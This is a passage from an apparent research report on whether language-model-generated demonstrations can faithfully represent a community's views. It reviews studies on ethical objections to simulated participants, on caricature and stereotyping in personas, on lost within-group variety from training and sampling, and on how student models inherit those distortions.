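Even a perfectly accurate generator would raise a moral problem, because the people it imitates had no say in its use. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed using models in place of human participants. They accept that later models may fix many of the technical faults. Their deeper objection is that people lose power when models replace them. A research participant can withhold data, drop out, complain, or report the researchers to a regulator, and a model won't do any of this on a community's behalf. Some communities may not want to take part, but Agnew and colleagues think developers should ask them. The moderators who deleted He and colleagues' survey from Reddit had the chance to refuse it.

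The objection applies even to outsiders who are well informed about a group. Wang and colleagues point out that relatives and caretakers have often spoken for autistic people and pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. Many of those relatives presumably knew a lot about autism and meant well.

The objection is strongest for questions about what someone's life is like. Being a woman may influence a person's view on gun control, but an answer to "What is it like to be a woman?" has authority because it comes from experience. A model-written demonstration that answers in the first person describes an experience nobody had. According to *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), reading such accounts could distress members of the community, especially if they misrepresent or trivialize people's experiences.

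People can object to a simulated member of a group even when its answers are mostly accurate. Albrecht (2025), in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, describes "Amina", a simulated refugee in a camp in Chad. Amina answered 80% of the questions correctly in a test against real survey data. Humanitarian workers at a workshop still objected, and one asked why anyone would use AI "when there are millions of refugees who can tell their stories". The project proposes that communities should have the right to approve, change or reject how a model portrays them. A developer could offer them the same right over demonstrations before training on them.

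Defenders of generated answers can reply that a model needn't replace anyone. Wang and colleagues themselves think generated answers can be acceptable in pilot studies, or for labeling datasets that would cost too much to label by hand. A model might also bring up views that nobody in the room holds. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this with 19 undergraduates who met to recommend sustainability policies for their university. GPT-4o followed a transcript of the discussion and created personas of people the policies would affect, such as the owner of a small local business. The delegates agreed strongly that this started discussion of missing perspectives, and some groups raised the business owner's worries about cost with a panel of experts. The delegates rejected most of the personas' questions, often because they were too general.

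Fulay and Roy had no comparison group, and they didn't ask any business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them. One delegate feared that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". Still, the delegates could argue with a persona or ignore it, which limited the damage a bad one could do. A student model can't argue with or ignore a bad demonstration, so this defense is weaker for generated training data than for generated discussion points.

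The argument that simulation spares people harm is harder to dismiss. Agnew and colleagues found it in six of the 16 proposals they reviewed, and they concede that the models' technical faults don't undermine it. But it applies only to some questions, since asking people about healthcare policy, for example, seldom hurts them. It also applies most to subjects where a false account could do the most damage. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) gives the example of trauma, where simulated responses produced without survivors' input can trivialize their experiences.

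*Justice After Identity* (2026) sensibly argues that policymakers might use personas to anticipate objections to a proposal, but that a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. By the same reasoning, a developer could use a generator to find questions worth asking members, but shouldn't present the generator's answers as the members' own.

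## Do the examples exaggerate what sets the group apart?

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write forum comments as a man and as a non-binary person. In the comments about learning to read guitar music, the man praised an online guide for its clear explanations. The non-binary person said that the guitar allowed self-expression that "transcends the limits of gender" and praised the guitar community for being accepting. In the comments about cars, the man was delighted with his Ford Mustang, while the non-binary person liked vehicles with a gender-neutral design.

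GPT-4 didn't invent the importance of gender, which surely matters to many non-binary people. It exaggerated it.

### Measuring a caricature

Cheng and colleagues took their definition of caricature from writing about portraits. A caricaturist drawing a politician who has a large nose makes the nose even larger, which makes the politician easier to recognize. A drawing with every feature wrong wouldn't be a caricature, because nobody would recognize the person.

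Cheng and colleagues tested whether a persona's answers are identifiable, which they call individuation. They had GPT-4 write 100 comments on a topic as the persona and another 100 as "a person". They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on 80% of the comments and had it label the rest. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The classifier's average accuracy was above 50% for every persona, and above 95% for every persona when the prompt was an interview instead of a forum. This alone doesn't show a fault, since members of a group may really answer differently from other people.

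Exaggeration is harder to measure. Cheng and colleagues used two sets of GPT-4 text as reference points. In the default-persona set, GPT-4 writes about the topic as "a person". In the default-topic set, it writes as the persona with no topic given. They then found the words that best separate the two sets. For a non-binary person writing about how to dress for a funeral, the persona words include "gender", "identity" and "society", and the topic words include "funeral", "colors" and "wearing".

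Once software has turned the words into numbers, the difference between the two averages gives an axis running from the topic words to the persona words. Each answer gets a similarity *s* to this axis, between −1 and 1, which is higher when the answer is closer to the persona words. The exaggeration score rescales the average similarity using the two reference points:

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{s_{\text{persona answer}} - s_{\text{default persona}}}{s_{\text{default topic}} - s_{\text{default persona}}}$$

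Suppose the similarity is 0.10 for the persona's answers, −0.20 for the default persona's and 0.30 for the default topic's. The score is (0.10 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, so the persona's answers are 60% of the way from an ordinary comment about funerals to a general statement about being non-binary.

### Which groups and topics scored highest

Cheng and colleagues tried 14 personas besides the plain "person". In the forum setting, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average scores. The top personas in the interview setting were the same, except that an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona. The man and woman personas scored lowest.

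Exaggeration also depended on the topic. It was greatest for broad, uncontroversial topics, and the top five were health, philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. Health scored higher than abortion, for example. A prompt about "health" gives the generator very little to discuss, so it probably relies on the only other thing in the prompt, the persona. Cheng and colleagues tested this by narrowing the topic in five steps, from "health" to questions such as what was the best thing someone ever did for their mental health during a very dark period. The scores fell as the topics became more specific.

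Developers can therefore easily reduce the risk of exaggeration by asking the generator narrow questions. The question from He and colleagues about how to tax legalized marijuana is fairly safe, but their instruction to find questions that divide the forums tends to raise the risk.

Cheng and colleagues warn that an answer can score low and still contain stereotypes, and they use their "woman" persona as an example. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman without being given a topic, it often reviewed her new vacuum cleaner, so the persona words for "woman" include "vacuum" and "suction". A comment about holiday traditions is unlikely to mention suction, so it scores low even if it contains another cliché about women. The measure mainly catches stereotypes that appear in answers on unrelated topics.

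The score can also be too high. The persona words for a Black person discussing the removal of historic statues include "racism" and "race". Someone who wants a statue removed because it honors a slaveholder is talking about both racism and the statue, but the two are at opposite ends of the axis.

CoMPosT's larger limitation is that it contains no answers from people. It compares GPT-4's answers as a persona with GPT-4's other answers, so it can't show whether real members of the group would have mentioned their identity just as often. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did compare personas with people, and found that newer models gave race more prominence than the participants did. But they compared self-descriptions, where some mention of identity is normal. Surveys provide a better test for opinions.

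### How much a person's identity predicts

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave language models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and had them predict each person's answer to a question. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans on subjects such as gun laws and trust in banks, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which had respondents from 63 countries. Each question had about 100 respondents. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They prompted the models for a single answer in one version of the task and for the probability of each option in another.

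Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, so Chen and colleagues built four predictors that use no language model and fitted them to other people's answers in the same surveys. The simplest always predicts the most common answer to the question. A "demographic lookup" predicts the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The other two, a logistic regression and a random forest, are standard statistical methods that learn from the same demographics the language models were given.

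On the American survey, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model matched it, and the logistic regression did better than both at 62.2%. On the international survey, the lookup was right 38.8% of the time and no language model exceeded 27.7%. The models also did worse on measures that gave credit for near misses. The simple predictors had an advantage because they learned from real answers to these exact questions. Still, the language models predicted people no better than a lookup table, which weakens any defense of their stereotypes on the grounds that they predict people well.

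To measure stereotyping, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between groups, known as η² (eta squared). It is 0 if every group has the same average answer, and 1 if all the members of each group answer alike and the groups differ. Their stereotyping index is the share among simulated people minus the share among real people.

Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles (whether men should work while women look after the home), but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models. The gap was even wider for confidence in banks, where politics explained about 1.5% of the real variation and as much as 67% in the models. Between 13% and 24% of real respondents in each of seven political categories had a great deal of confidence in them.

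These are extreme cases. The median index was between 0.03 and 0.14, depending on the model, survey and prompt, excluding one model that mostly failed to produce usable output on one test. Some of that may be noise. Chen and colleagues calculated the human share from thousands of people but the model's share from about 100 per question. If you sort 100 random answers into seven groups, the groups will explain about 6% of the variation by chance. The problem could be worse for countries because there are so many of them. Chance could account for a good part of the smaller medians, though it can't explain a jump from 1.5% to 67%.

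Larger models were no better. In every comparison where both models gave mostly usable answers, the larger model in each family had a higher median index than the smaller one. For example, with the prompt that asked for probabilities, Sonnet's median on the American survey was 0.104 and Haiku's was 0.059. All four models are behind the best available in late 2026, but these results give no reason to think a developer can fix the problem by paying for a larger model.

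### What happens when the developer asks for one answer

The single-answer prompt could make a model look prejudiced even if its estimates of each group's views are exactly right. Suppose 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives support some policy, and the model's estimates match these figures. If it has to predict one person's view, its best prediction is "support" for a liberal and "oppose" for a conservative. After a hundred such predictions for each group, all the simulated liberals support the policy and all the simulated conservatives oppose it. The gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 100, and politics now explains all of the variation in the answers.

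This can't fully explain Chen and colleagues' result, because the median index stayed positive under the other prompt, which let the models spread their probability over several options. For both Claude models on the American survey, the median was slightly higher than with single answers.

But single answers are a serious problem for anyone writing demonstrations, even if they are only an effect of the prompt. He and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one answer per forum, and many developers would do the same. If the generator always gives the most likely answer, a small real difference between two communities will become a total one in the training data, even if the generator models both communities accurately. Asking for each group's percentages instead, as Amin and colleagues did, avoids this.

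### Exaggerating the groups and flattening them

Chen and colleagues present their result as the opposite of the familiar worry that models flatten groups. They write that the simulated population is "not a blurred copy of the real one" but a caricature. By flattening they mean blurring the differences between groups, whereas this report means losing the variety within a group. A model can lose that variety while exaggerating the differences between groups, and a high η² partly reflects how alike the members of each group are.

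The reason is that total variation has two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}, \qquad \eta^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The between-group part is the variance of the groups' average answers, and the within-group part is the average variance among members of the same group. The between-group share, η², rises if the averages move apart or if members of the same group become more alike.

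Suppose two groups of equal size have real average opinions of 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation within each group, or how far members typically are from their group's average, is 0.3. Each average is 0.05 from the midpoint, so the between-group variance is 0.05², or 0.0025. The within-group variance is 0.3², or 0.09. The between-group share of the total variance is therefore 0.0025 / 0.0925, or about 3%. A model then simulates the same groups with averages of 0.3 and 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the between-group share when both the averages and the standard deviation change, and when only one of them does.

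| | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Total variance | Between-group share (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.0925 | 3% |
| Averages move apart | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 31% |
| Members become more alike | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 20% |
| Both | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 80% |

When both changes occur, differences between groups account for 80% of the variation, and the total variance falls by almost half. The simulated groups are further apart than the real ones, and their members agree with each other far more.

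The third row shows a limit of the stereotyping index. The share rises from 3% to 20% even though the model's averages for both groups are exactly right. So a positive index could come entirely from lost variety, without any exaggeration of the average difference.

Chen and colleagues also compared the proportion of each group at the high end of the scale. Sonnet's typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. This measure doesn't settle the question, because lost variety can widen the gap too. If opinions in the example follow a bell curve, about 43% of one real group and 57% of the other are above the midpoint, a gap of 13 points. Shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 widens the gap to 38 points, nearly three times as large, without moving either average.

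Developers need different fixes for the two problems. More varied demonstrations would help if the averages are right but the members are too alike. If the averages are wrong, varied demonstrations would still be centered on the wrong opinion.

Both problems seem to appear together in a newer model. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which has since been revised to use Claude Opus 5.5. When the model saw only demographics, the simulated people's attitudes had an average correlation of 0.57 with their political ideology, compared with 0.26 for the real people. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, roughly 32% against 7% here. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.70 times the human figure, close to the 0.74 in the table's last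 row, so the table's example is plausible.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found something similar across 28 models and 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. Simulated people's attitudes on different subjects were more tightly connected than real people's. Demographic traits accounted for much more of the connection, so someone who knew a simulated person's demographics could guess a lot about their opinions.

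Models may rely on group stereotypes even when a prompt gives them more than demographics to use. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compared its predictions with the person's new answers in 19 studies. The average accuracy was 0.748 with all this information and 0.746 with demographics alone. Peng and colleagues take this as a first sign that the model relied on stereotypes even when it had a lot of information about the individual. That's a reasonable guess, but the earlier answers may reveal little about some of the new questions. The extra information also improved another measure, the correlation between predictions and people's answers, from 0.145 to 0.197.

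### Groups that really do differ

Some groups do disagree, though, and a model that represents them should show it. Republicans and Democrats, for example, have different views on government health insurance. If a generator gave both parties the same moderate answer to avoid stereotyping, its demonstrations would be useless for teaching either party's perspective. Cheng and colleagues accept this too, so they count distinctive answers as caricature only if the answers also exaggerate.

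A difference in the examples isn't evidence of a fault unless it is larger than the difference among real members, and checking that requires data from those members.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, made this comparison for the two American parties. Real Republicans and Democrats had placed themselves on scales for ten political issues in a national election survey. Six models estimated where each party stood on the same scales. Because the study compares average positions, lost variety within the parties can't explain its results. It describes the exaggeration with a number γ:

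$$\hat{m}_R = m_R + \gamma\,(m_R - m_D)$$

Here $m_R$ and $m_D$ are the real average positions of Republicans and Democrats, and $\hat{m}_R$ is the model's estimate for Republicans. The estimate is correct if γ is 0 and exaggerates a real difference between the parties if γ is positive.

GPT-4's average γ was 0.89. If Republicans actually averaged 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats averaged 3, GPT-4's estimate for Republicans would be about 6.8, close to the end of the scale. The other models ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. Survey respondents who estimated the parties' positions also exaggerated, but less. Their average γ was 0.44, which would put Republicans at about 5.9.

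The comparison may overstate how much the models exaggerate, because the survey's Republicans placed themselves while the models placed the Republican Party, whose official position may be more extreme than its average supporter's. But the human estimators answered the same question about the party as the models did, so the wording can't explain why the models exaggerated more than the humans. The averages also hide a lot of variation between issues. On a separate questionnaire about moral values, most models exaggerated less, and one slightly understated the differences.

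Exaggerated differences between parties may also affect more than individual answers. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) found that personas with explicit party loyalties separated almost completely by party in simulated social networks.

In Chen and colleagues' results, models sometimes produced large differences between groups whose real answers barely differed. One question in the international survey asks whether the government or individuals should be responsible for making sure that people are provided for. Real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, but Sonnet's simulated respondents differed by 74. Across that survey, 28% of Sonnet's comparisons had a real gap of at most 10 points and a simulated gap of at least 25. For two of the other models, the share was as high as 41%.

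The models often got the direction wrong as well. Sonnet picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Confusing first place with second is a small mistake when the real groups barely differ. But a developer who used these answers as demonstrations would teach the student model that education decides people's views on welfare, and toning the answers down would not make that accurate. By Cheng and colleagues' definition, this is closer to giving a group the wrong trait than to caricature.

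The best evidence that models don't exaggerate group differences comes from a study of questionnaires about work. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer as Lithuanian employees, using the profiles of real people who had answered the same questions. They then changed one detail of each profile and ran the models again. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. Changing the level of education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, although only 15 of the real employees had stopped at secondary school. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06, and the real men and women didn't differ significantly.

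On average, these models didn't exaggerate the group's differences, although each simulated person used a narrower range of the answer scale than real people did. The models varied widely, with the managerial role shifting answers by 0.18 to 0.98 standard deviations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest shift, and on one measure of work performance its shift was more than twice the real difference.

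The real gap of 0.46 also reflects more than job title, because real managers differ from other employees in other ways, perhaps in age or education. The models' profiles changed only in the title, so a model that moves its answers by the full real gap may be giving the title too much weight.

The difference in subject matter probably explains some of the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results. Managers plausibly do feel more engaged at work, and few people have a strong stereotype of how Lithuanian women feel about organizational change, whereas stereotypes about what conservatives think of gender roles are common. If stereotypes are the reason, generated demonstrations are most likely to exaggerate on political and identity-related questions, where developers often want a community's perspective.

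## Do the examples lose the disagreement inside the group?

People who share an identity disagree with each other more than a language model's imitations of them do. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang and colleagues also measured how much the answers within each group varied in four ways. One measure counted unusual words and word pairs, two measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, and one counted how many points on a five-point scale the answers covered. The answers from all four models varied less than people's answers for nearly every identity and measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five points. On immigration, for example, a group of a hundred simulated women could include none at either end of the political scale.

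People placed their own answers on that scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. If GPT-3.5 graded cautiously, that could explain part of that result, but not the other three measures. The finding also extends beyond these 2023 models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists six studies that found less variation in simulated answers than in people's, and adds that the loss may be worse for groups the internet represents poorly.

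### Does learning likely text narrow the answers?

Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for predicting likely text discourages a wide range of answers, so newer models trained the same way will have the same fault.

That overstates what the training does, because a perfect fit keeps the minority answer. Take the earlier example of demonstrations split seven to three. If *q* is the probability the student gives to the majority answer, its average loss is:

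$$\bar{L}(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when *q* is 0.7. It rises to 0.93 when *q* is 0.95 and grows without limit as *q* approaches 1, so it penalizes a student heavily for dropping the minority answer.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make the argument in general form. They measure variety by the chance *C* that two answers to the same question match. For a group split 70 to 30, that is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. For a model that splits its answers 95 to 5 it is about 0.91, so the model repeats itself about 1.6 times as often as the group. They prove that the gap has a limit:

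$$|C_{\text{model}} - C_{\text{group}}| \le \sqrt{\text{loss}_{\text{model}} - \text{loss}_{\text{lowest possible}}}$$

In the example, the extra loss is 0.32, so the gap can't exceed 0.57. The actual gap is about 0.33. As the extra loss falls to zero, the gap must too.

Real training never gets a perfect fit, and errors from small samples tend to make a model repeat itself more. If a group splits 50 to 50, a model that learns a 60 to 40 split in either direction from an unlucky sample will repeat itself slightly too often. But a model can also start out too varied and stay that way, so imperfect training doesn't always increase repetition.

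Skobelev and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before training, three of the four repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real people from the same demographic group. After about 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, all four were within 10% of the human level on a typical question. Smaller sets were less reliable. The fourth model started near the human level, but early training pushed it to 2.2 times that level on one survey before it fell back.

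These were multiple-choice questions, and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters. The examples also came from people, not from a generator that might itself lack variety. A model that fit its pre-training data perfectly would reproduce the mix of views on the web, which may differ considerably from the mix among a group's members.

### What later training removes

Preference training is different, because it can narrow a model's answers even when it works perfectly. It pushes the model towards answers that people score highly, while limiting how far the model moves from where it started. The ideal result of the standard method is:

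$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π is the probability of answer *y* to question *x*, *r* is the score, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a model begins with the correct 70 to 30 split, the majority answer scores one point higher, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e², about 7.4, so the split becomes roughly 95 to 5. Collecting more preference data won't fix this, because 95 to 5 is the optimum of the training objective.

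Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators tend to prefer answers a model is already likely to produce, even among equally correct ones. Conventional opinions could therefore get higher scores without anyone intending it, even from annotators who don't dislike the minority.

Most of the loss of variety doesn't always happen during preference training, though. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the variety the model had after pre-training.

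| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Fine-tuning accounted for the largest share of the loss in both versions. Two other models had written the roughly 2.3 million demonstrations for the Think version, and Karouzos and colleagues link its steep loss to that narrow source. The Instruct version's demonstrations came from a wider range of sources. The developers built the Instruct version on top of the fine-tuned Think version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sources, but the explanation fits with how likelihood training works.

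On PRISM, the collection of prompts that Castricato and colleagues used for their personas, the Think version lost 78% of its variety. Across the tasks, the wording generally stayed as varied or became more so, while the meaning converged. A developer who skims a hundred such answers could easily mistake different phrasing for different opinions.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, looked at opinions directly. Three models, each tested before and after this later training, answered 59 survey questions about the economy as interviewees. Another model then sorted their free-text answers into the survey's options. For the largest model, about 27% of the answers given before the later training would have had to change to match real Americans' answers, compared with 43% after it. The later training also made the answers 8 to 14 times more alike in wording, even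 at a sampling setting meant to increase variety.

The pre-trained models shrank differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the later versions roughly doubled them. So the training that produced the later versions may be partly responsible both for exaggerating differences between groups and for making members of each group too alike.

When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for the percentages instead, the later versions generally did better than the pre-trained ones. A developer could use a model like Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate in that test, to estimate the mix of opinions, and a pre-trained model to write the demonstrations. But companies don't release the pre-trained versions of their strongest models. The pre-trained models also weren't especially accurate. By the measure above, they beat a guess that gave every option an equal share in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

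### What sampling removes

A trained model produces probabilities, and separate software uses them to pick each word. One setting, temperature, changes the probabilities first:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature *T* of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.6, a 70 to 30 split between two one-word answers becomes 80 to 20, and at 0.3 it becomes 94 to 6. If preference training had already moved the split to 95 to 5, a temperature of 0.6 would make it about 99 to 1.

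Other settings remove unlikely words. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable words, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold, usually between 0.9 and 0.95 (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). With a threshold of 0.9, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 95% will never answer "no".

Developers have good reason to use these settings, because an odd word early in a long text can make the rest incoherent. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that excluding unlikely words and training models further both help keep long text coherent but reduce its variety.

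Raising the temperature did not make GPT-4's answers as varied as people's. Wang and colleagues tried 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the answers still varied less on three of four measures. The fourth, the count of unusual words, reached the human level only because GPT-4 was writing nonsense by 1.4, such as "potions cutramTes frequently sandwiched".

This happens because temperature acts on words, not opinions. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 94% and "no" 5%, and divides the last 1% evenly among 50,000 nonsense words. Raising the temperature to 1.4 lifts "no" from 5% to about 6%, but the nonsense from 1% to 43%. Real models don't spread the remainder so evenly, so they break down more slowly. Still, *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), which covers 14 models, reports that a higher temperature often moves probability to invalid text before it restores enough variety. Filtering out the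 unlikely words didn't effectively recover the variety either.

### Predicting a survey before it happened

A simulated person might seem too typical because the model has too little information about them. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the demographic profiles of 1,271 people who had taken a 2025 survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county, along with each person's answers to 258 questions. The model then simulated each person's answers to 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey. The researchers registered these predictions before the survey began, so the model can't have memorized the results.

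Its ranking of the questions by average answer correlated fairly well (0.71) with the ranking from the 1,161 people who later responded. It was much worse at predicting which questions would divide people, where the correlation was 0.31 and could be chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of the answers averaged 0.06 for the simulated residents and 0.10 for the real ones.

For example, 85% of the simulated residents said they walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of real residents. Every simulated resident who gave a usable answer said they never cycled. But the simulated answers varied more than the real ones on 5 of the 22 questions, including one about being able to afford to stay in the area.

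These figures describe the whole population, so if GPT-4.1 also exaggerated the differences between groups, the members of each group must have been even more alike than the figures suggest. The sampling temperature of 0.3 probably also reduced variety. Bafna and colleagues chose it in pilot tests and kept it fixed, so the study can't show how much variety a higher temperature would have restored.

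They also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1, each on the answers of 85 people from an earlier survey. The correlation for variance rose to 0.44 and 0.43, and the average variance rose to 0.09, only slightly below the human figure. That is a big improvement from so few people. But the answers were often spread across the wrong options, which a developer who checks only the amount of variety would miss. One version's answers differed significantly from people's on 21 of the 22 questions and the other's on all 22, compared with 20 before fine-tuning. Both versions fit people's answers worse than the original model did on the question of how many neighbors they know by name.

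### Which views go missing

Book reviews are a convenient place to look for missing opinions because thousands of people have reviewed the same book and many disliked it. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, used 100 books from the website Goodreads. For each book, software sorted the sentences of 1,000 human reviews by topic, then grouped the reviews into five "perspectives" by the mix of topics each discussed.

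A separate set of human reviews covered 4.88 of the five perspectives on average. With an ordinary prompt, the five models covered between 1.4 and 2.1. Neither a higher temperature nor assigned personas took any model above about 2.5. With personas, Gemini 2.5's reviews touched on 98% of the topics people had raised, but they rarely combined those topics the way different readers do and covered only 1.6 perspectives.

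Rarer topics made up too small a share of the models' reviews, and so did negative opinions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human reviews had an average sentiment of 0.03, while GPT-4.1's had 0.92 with the ordinary prompt. Some of the gap in perspectives may only reflect the length of the reviews, since Majer and colleagues built the perspectives from topic counts and a one-line review can't mention many topics. The gap in sentiment is harder to attribute to length.

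Fan fiction comes closer to a community's own writing. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared Harry Potter stories by five open models with short texts from an online fan archive. A human text counted as "reached" if at least one of a model's stories was close to it in meaning. A second human sample of the same size reached 89% of the texts, while the models averaged 40% at a temperature of 0.3 and 53% at 1.0. The gap between models and people was widest for the texts least like the rest.

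The texts that the best-performing model reached had more dialogue and more of Hogwarts and the familiar characters. Those it missed were more likely to include sentence fragments and characters from outside the series. Part of the difference may come from the task, because the models were asked only for a short Harry Potter story and the fans weren't writing to that prompt. When several models' stories were pooled, each added model helped less, and the pool still reached fewer texts than the human sample did. This suggests that a developer who uses several generators won't recover most of what a single one leaves out.

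Models leave views out even when a single answer has room for several. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 60 questions. They used the judgments of 1,208 Americans to measure what share of the viewpoints on each question the models' answers represented. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 means every viewpoint is represented.

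Telling the generator to produce more unusual opinions could raise a score like this without helping the community. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a wider range of views is an improvement only if people actually hold them, and that rewordings of one position shouldn't count as separate views. A generator told to produce diverse opinions might easily produce both rewordings and views that nobody holds.

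### How often a small set misses a view

Developers who put examples in a prompt often have room for only a few, and a small set can miss a view by luck alone. If a share *s* of the answers express the view, the chance that *n* random examples all leave it out is:

$$P(\text{missing}) = (1-s)^n$$

Suppose 5% of a community's members hold a view, and the developer picks 12 members' answers at random. The chance that none of the answers expresses the view is 0.95¹², or 54%. If a generator writes the 12 answers instead and produces the view half as often as members do, the chance that the view is missing rises to 0.975¹², or 74%.

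So a dozen examples will miss the view more often than not, even if real members write them all. The generator makes this worse, but the size of the set is the larger problem, especially when a community has several small minorities. If four separate views each belong to 5% of members, 12 random answers from members will include all four only about 3% of the time.

With more examples, the view is less likely to be left out by chance. A developer needs 59 answers from members to have a 95% chance of including it at least once, or 119 from the generator that halves its share. But a larger set doesn't correct the share. Among 1,000 generated examples, about 25 would express the view instead of 50, and none would if the sampling settings had excluded it.

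A developer who already knows about the view can add an example of it. But in a set of 12, one example is 8% of the total, so adding even one gives the view more weight than it has among members.

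## What does a model pick up when it is trained on such examples?

Besides the opinion stated in a demonstration, a student model may learn how strongly to favor that opinion, how to phrase it and how much the group's members disagree. It may also pick up leanings of the model that wrote the examples, even if no example mentions them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a student can end up with an amplified caricature of its teacher's social biases. That is plausible, but the survey infers it from other research and doesn't test it.

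A direct test would train one model on group members' own answers and another on generated answers to the same questions, then compare both models' answers with those of members left out of the training data. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a group's perspective. The closest studies trained models either on real groups' opinions or on generated text about something else, so applying their findings here takes some inference.

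### Learning the opinions and overdoing them

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed, including 200 that separated Democrats from Republicans. A model reworded some of these questions 25 times each, and every training example paired a rewording with one group's most common answer. They built 11 training sets with different shares of each group's answers, from all one group's to all the other's. They did the same for pairs of groups that differed in education or religion, and trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

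If 70% of the examples give Democrats' answers, a model that reproduces that balance should match Democrats on 70% of the questions where it matches either party. Instead, on questions the training had covered, every model exaggerated the imbalance in its training data, for every pair of groups.

Some of this could come from counting only each student's most likely answer, which turns a 70 to 30 split into 100 to 0. But the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, and when they tested the students on the training examples. The cause is unclear, since the small models that Skobelev and colleagues trained on people's survey answers ended up close to the human level of repetition. Students that reasoned before answering also stayed much closer to the mix of answers in their training data.

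The lean also spread to questions that the training hadn't covered, though the effect there was smaller and leveled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. So if a generator skews a community's answers on taxes and immigration, a model trained on those answers could also become skewed on subjects that no example mentions.

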